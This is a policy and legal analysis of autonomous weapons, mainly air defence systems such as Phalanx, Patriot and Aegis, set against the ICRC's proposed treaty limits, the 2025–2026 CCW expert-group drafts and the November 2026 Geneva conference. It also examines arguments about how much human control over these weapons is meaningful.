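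The hardware and offices for attack and defence have also moved closer together. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Pentagon created a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. According to Vincent, the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would gather the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. A tracker that one team develops for shooting down drones could then reach a team building attack drones much more easily. This is a reason to expect defensive work to influence offensive work, but it does not yet show that it has.

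The other reading is that the limit held. When the US Navy added boats and helicopters as targets, it put a person in charge of firing at them. Harop's users reportedly kept human control over attacks on vehicles, and buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for an approval step that its designers had left out. Anduril's Altius drones could by some measures carry out a whole attack on their own, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision. Just Security also knows of no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

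The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist, and they’ve been here a very long time* argues that the person who gives approval in such a system serves as "ethical cover" for an almost entirely mechanical act, and Bode and Watts make a related argument about air defence crews. This criticism has some force when the operator has four seconds, but much less when a sentry gun's operator may have half an hour or a Phalanx operator is watching one boat on a camera. Buyers of the Super aEgis II seem to have wanted the password because they expected the machine to be wrong, which suggests that they did not see approval as a formality.

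The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that permission crept from missiles towards people, because armed forces accepted automatic attacks on some crewed machines at about the same time as they accepted them on missiles. Canning's precedents included the anti-submarine mine CAPTOR and the ship-hunting Tomahawk, which SIPRI dates to the 1980s. Harpy followed in the early 1990s, several years before Phalanx could fire at boats in any mode.

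This also weakens the claim that a limit protected people in vehicles. As far as the sentry guns show, it protected individual people, and probably people in small boats, but it did not reliably protect the crews of radars, tanks, ships or submarines, because many forces never applied it to those targets. The evidence better supports the view that forces required an operator's approval when they were less confident of recognising the target. A submarine or an enemy radar gives off a distinctive signal, while a fishing boat can look like an attack boat, and a farmer like an infiltrator. If so, better recognition software would do more to remove the operator than any habit learned from Phalanx.

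Jamming also encourages autonomy, but forces have responded to it differently. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at a vehicle, can also protect uncrewed vehicles. SIPRI reports that in this use it apparently shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator, even though it targets only munitions. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the V2U drone can still choose a target after losing contact.

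## International proposals to limit autonomous weapons to military objects

Armed forces imposed most of the limits described so far on themselves and can lift them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, has asked states since 2021 to write similar limits into a treaty. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

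### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks whatever its sensors match to a general *target profile*, such as a certain shape, speed or radar signature. Ships' close-in guns fit this definition, at least in automatic mode. So do landmines, which the ICRC considers rudimentary autonomous weapons. Air defences get no special treatment for being defensive, because the law of war counts violence against an adversary as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

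The ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which it thinks is likely to include weapons that rely on machine learning. The other is any weapon designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within these limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships.
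- **Time and place:** a limited period and a limited area.
- **Scale:** a limited number of engagements.
- **Surroundings:** only situations in which no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, an operator who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The reasoning starts from the premise that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon they must judge early, because nobody chooses the target later. In the ICRC's view, the attack therefore begins when the crew activates the automatic mode, not when the gun fires. At that moment the crew must be satisfied that every shot the system might take will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the mode is on.

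Nobody can judge in advance whether a target will be lawful if its legal status keeps changing. A soldier becomes protected once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a truck that carries troops in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon. A cruise missile, by contrast, remains a military object throughout its flight.

The ICRC argues that its proposed limits on targets mostly match what armed forces already do. Autonomous weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them. The ICRC wants states to make these practices legally binding before armed forces abandon them.

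The ICRC's distinction also has a precedent in the law on mines. In 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off, but mines that a vehicle sets off remained legal. An anti-vehicle mine follows the machine-against-machine rule in its simplest form, yet it kills the people in the vehicle. Canning's proposal has the same gap, because it would let a machine destroy a weapon while a person is still holding it.

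### A missile, a fighter, an airliner and a troop transport

Suppose that states adopted all of these limits, and a battery in automatic mode detected four objects.

| Object | May the battery fire by itself? | What depends on correct identification or classification |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Yes | Whether it really is a missile |
| Enemy fighter | Yes | Whether it is an enemy's |
| Airliner on a scheduled flight | No | Whether the system or the crew recognises it |
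| Airliner chartered to carry enemy troops | No, but a person may order the attack | Who is aboard |

A missile is the easy case because it has no one aboard. A fighter jet has a pilot, but the weapon is aimed at the aircraft, so the ban on targeting people does not protect the pilot. Limiting targets to military objects does not protect friendly pilots either, since their jets are the same kind of object as the enemy's. The law of war mainly protects civilians and combatants who can no longer fight, and it leaves friendly fire largely to armed forces' own procedures.

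The limit on targets makes the most difference for the chartered airliner. It is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it, like the requisitioned civilian vehicle in the ICRC's example. The same aircraft may carry tourists the next day, and radar cannot distinguish the two uses. An automatic mode would therefore not be allowed to fire on it, even when an attack would be lawful. A purpose-built military transport would probably be a permitted target. The ICRC does not mention such aircraft, but it counts armoured personnel carriers, which do the same job on the ground, as military by nature.

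For the scheduled airliner, forbidding the target does little by itself. No force puts airliners on its target list, and the crews that shot them down between 1988 and 2024 mostly took them for something else. The limits on time and place would help more. Imagine, with invented figures, that 20 airliners a day cross the area a battery can reach and that each takes five minutes to do so. If the battery stays in automatic mode all day, it exposes all 20 to a possible error. If it is in automatic mode for only ten minutes, the expected number is

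20 × (10 + 5) ÷ 1,440 = about 0.2.

The computer is as likely as before to misread any one aircraft, but it has about a hundredth as many chances to do so. This supports Captain Galluch's practice of keeping the automatic setting ready but switched off.

The limit on surroundings causes the most trouble for air defence. Read strictly, it would rule out automatic mode anywhere near a town, which is where Iron Dome and the batteries around Kyiv mostly operate. A looser reading would count only civilians close to the point of interception, but wreckage can land several kilometres beyond it. Crews could still approve each shot themselves, but the delay would matter much more against a salvo of ballistic missiles than against a slow drone. The civilians whom the limit protects from debris are often those the missile would have hit. A state whose cities are under attack is unlikely to accept this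 limit without an exception for incoming munitions, and such an exception would be reasonable.

A cap on the number of engagements has a similar problem. A cap low enough to stop a system from repeating an error may also leave a ship defenceless halfway through a saturation attack.

The ICRC gives less prominence to precautions than to its target list, but they may matter more to air defence crews. Attackers must take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and a force cannot excuse itself by saying that its weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon or method would give a person time to intervene and reduce the harm, the law may require the force to use it. For a ship near an air corridor, this favours semi-automatic mode against one subsonic missile 80 seconds away, but allows automatic mode against several supersonic missiles because a person could not intervene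 in time anyway.

None of the target limits would have saved the Tornado in 2003, because Patriot's target list contained only missiles, which are military by nature. The requirement that users understand the weapon comes closer to doing so. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, besides its intended targets, could trigger a strike. This standard would have required a commander to ask for Patriot's test results, which showed misclassified tracks, before switching on automatic mode. The requirement is meant to protect civilians, but asking for those results would also have protected the airmen.

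### The Geneva text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

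By 18 December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on much of a draft, its *Rolling text* (2025). The draft is much weaker than the ICRC's proposal and would not ban weapons that target people. It would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires, and attacks on civilians. Existing law already forbids all of these or comes close to doing so.

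The draft lists limits on targets only among the measures that states "should" take. One measure is to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Another is to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". The draft does not define that phrase or add the words "by nature", so a government could argue that the chartered airliner is a military object while troops are aboard.

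The definition in the December draft covered any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, including air defences in automatic mode. A system still counted if a person had set the target parameters beforehand, so Aegis would have counted even though a ship's captain sets its doctrine statements in advance. But the GGE on LAWS also left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Air defences are the obvious candidates for exclusion, since they are the most common weapons that fit the definition and have the most supporters.

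The clause on exclusions does not identify the systems to be excluded or the states that wanted it. The United States has a clear interest in such an exclusion because its own policy exempts supervised defences from senior review. Any other state that relies on these systems also has an interest, and at least 89 states have some form of air defence. It is harder to identify which governments have publicly supported an exclusion. In November 2026, the United States and Russia took positions on whether there should be binding rules at all, and a state that prevents binding rules does not need to ask for an exception to them.

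Some of the draft's more modest provisions address the problems seen in air defence better than its target limits do. Under the draft, states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets, test weapons in realistic simulations, give operators interfaces they can understand, and take steps against automation bias. Each of these measures corresponds to a failure that investigators found in the Patriot system. These provisions are also recommendations, and military psychologists gave armies most of this advice years ago.

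The experts revised the text again in June and July 2026 and adopted a final report on 4 September, so the December wording shows only what states would provisionally accept at that point. The lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the new definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if they can find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" while their human operator does nothing.

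The words about loss of life could matter a great deal to air defence. The definition depends on what a system is capable of, and Phalanx can shoot down a jet with two people in it, so it would count as a *lethal* autonomous weapon. A government could argue instead that a gun meant for missiles is not lethal, because normally nobody dies when Phalanx destroys a missile. The first reading is closer to the wording, and the government's reading would give states an exemption for missile defence without an explicit clause.

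Sari concentrates on the other phrase, "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts that a weapon needs to work. The new wording is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change from one engagement to the next. The group's chair told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old, a claim that EJIL: Talk! considers open to question. On a literal reading, a radar aircraft that feeds tracks to a missile battery might become part of an autonomous weapon and need its own legal review.

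In 2003, the problem was partly in the connections between units. An AWACS aircraft had White's jet marked as friendly while the Patriot force was tracking it as unknown. A review of the whole network would have had a better chance of finding this mismatch than a review of each battery separately.

Sari calls the final report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but a mixed success as a definition. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not reflect all the progress states had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. In August the ICRC (2026) had defended the July draft's definition and prohibitions, and warned states not to weaken or narrow the definition.

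### The November 2026 conference

CCW members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

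Many countries supported a treaty. On 29 October, 163 had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

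The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and the wording grew weaker as the night went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the changes:

- **Thursday evening:** "consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a possible substitute for "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon:** a new text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
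- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday:** states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3.30 a.m.:** "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases dropped in the last step. Løvold, who plainly wants a treaty, also blames the United States. According to Jurist, the American delegation preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

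Nothing will change for air defence crews until 2029 at the earliest, and the machine-against-machine rule remains a matter of national policy until then. The mandate no longer includes the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so it allows discussion of a limit on targets but does not require it.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as a majority of states did in 1997 when they agreed to ban landmines because they thought the CCW's 1996 rules were too weak. Løvold thinks supporters now have no other choice. Such a treaty could contain the full limit on targets, since no single state could veto it, but the states with the most advanced air defences might well not join. The ICRC acknowledges that the reluctance of military powers has kept anti-personnel mines from disappearing.

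### Whether air defence has already lowered the standard

While diplomats discuss how much control people should keep over weapons, Bode and Watts believe armed forces have been answering the question in practice for decades. They call human control over air defences "meaningless" in two senses. First, an operator may be unable to deliberate at all because the system is too fast and the task too complex. Second, control has come to mean less over time as engineers handed more and more tasks to the computer, leaving people with a small but impossibly hard role.

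Bode and Watts then turn to norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate. They argue that states came to treat a few seconds with a veto button as a normal form of human control by buying such systems, using them and making only tactical changes after accidents, without anyone announcing that this was acceptable. If negotiators then require "meaningful human control" over all autonomous weapons, governments can point to Patriot or Phalanx and say they already have it.

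The first half of this claim is well supported, at least for Patriot. The US Army let automatic mode go from a discouraged option to the default, and did not reconsider the basic division of labour after the deaths of 2003. The Navy's practice with Aegis shows that this was not inevitable, so "air defence" may be too broad a term for a habit that was strongest in one service.

The ICRC, which wants strict rules, cites close-in guns under human supervision as an example of how militaries already restrict autonomous weapons. It asks that an operator be able to intervene, but not that the operator approve each shot. The Geneva draft of December 2025 required "context-appropriate" judgement and control, a phrase broad enough to cover a sailor with four seconds to press a button. Under both texts, human supervision is sufficient for some weapons, much as Bode and Watts feared.

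However, the ICRC wants to keep the restrictions found in air defence as well as the permission. It wants autonomous weapons limited to a narrow list of targets, a fixed place and a short period, and it cites current practice as an argument against autonomous weapons that target people.

An obvious reply to Bode and Watts is that air defence is a special case. A ship's crew accepts having only a veto because a supersonic missile arrives 24 seconds after it comes over the horizon, while an army that wants to attack a truck is not under that time pressure. Bode and Watts define a norm as what a particular group finds suitable in a particular context, which allows for this difference. The reply also has some support from past practice. The US Navy put a person in charge of firing when it extended Phalanx to shoot at boats, and buyers of a South Korean sentry gun asked for it to require a password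 before it could fire.

Armed forces have kept the permission for automatic fire while dropping the special reason for it. Patriot crews received automatic mode to counter Scuds, and it was still their default in a war with only nine ballistic missiles in a month. The Pentagon's clause on uncrewed boats omits the condition that an attack must be urgent or overwhelming. In neither case did anyone openly argue that a human veto alone is enough when there is time for more, which is how an unspoken norm would be expected to spread.

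So the reply holds only where a rule makes time pressure a condition of automatic fire. A rough version would compare the time available with the time a person needs. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check each target, one operator can deal with this many:

| Threat | Time available | Targets one operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 24 seconds | 1 |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 80 seconds | 4 |
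| Slow attack drone, seen at 10 kilometres | 200 seconds | 10 |
| Person walking towards a sentry gun, seen at 3 kilometres | 2,000 seconds | 100 |

Subtracting the interceptor's flight time would lower the numbers, most of all for the missiles, and adding a second operator would raise them. Under such a test, a ship could use automatic mode against a salvo of missiles, but a sentry gun could almost never use it. The test's weakness is that commanders choose the setting before they know how many weapons are coming. A time limit on automatic mode would help, because the crew would have to switch back when the attack was over.

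Bode and Watts propose a different safeguard. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They regard these three requirements as hard limits and add that an operator must be able to abort. The Patriot crews of 2003 met none of the three. They had not learned about the misclassifications, they were cut off from the wider air picture, and the Army had trained them to trust the system's label.

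A Phalanx operator facing a supersonic missile can meet the first condition through training and may meet the second, but can hardly meet the third because there is no time to question anything. Taken literally, the hard boundary would forbid automatic mode in the one situation where almost everyone accepts it. If Bode and Watts allow an exception, they again treat air defence as a special case and have to explain how to keep that exception from spreading.

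The ICRC avoids this difficulty by placing the decisive judgement earlier, when the crew activates the weapon. Bode and Watts place it at the moment the weapon is used against a particular target, and they doubt that earlier control can make up for a lack of control at that point. An Aegis captain who spends months writing and testing doctrine statements and then turns the key as missiles approach would come close to meeting the ICRC's standard, but would not meet Bode and Watts's if nobody could assess the individual shots.

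The ICRC has the better case on incoming missiles, because people can only exercise judgement in advance. Its case is weaker when aircraft are present. The battery south of Karbala spared the second F/A-18 because its officers looked at one track at the moment of firing, and no commander could have written that decision down beforehand.
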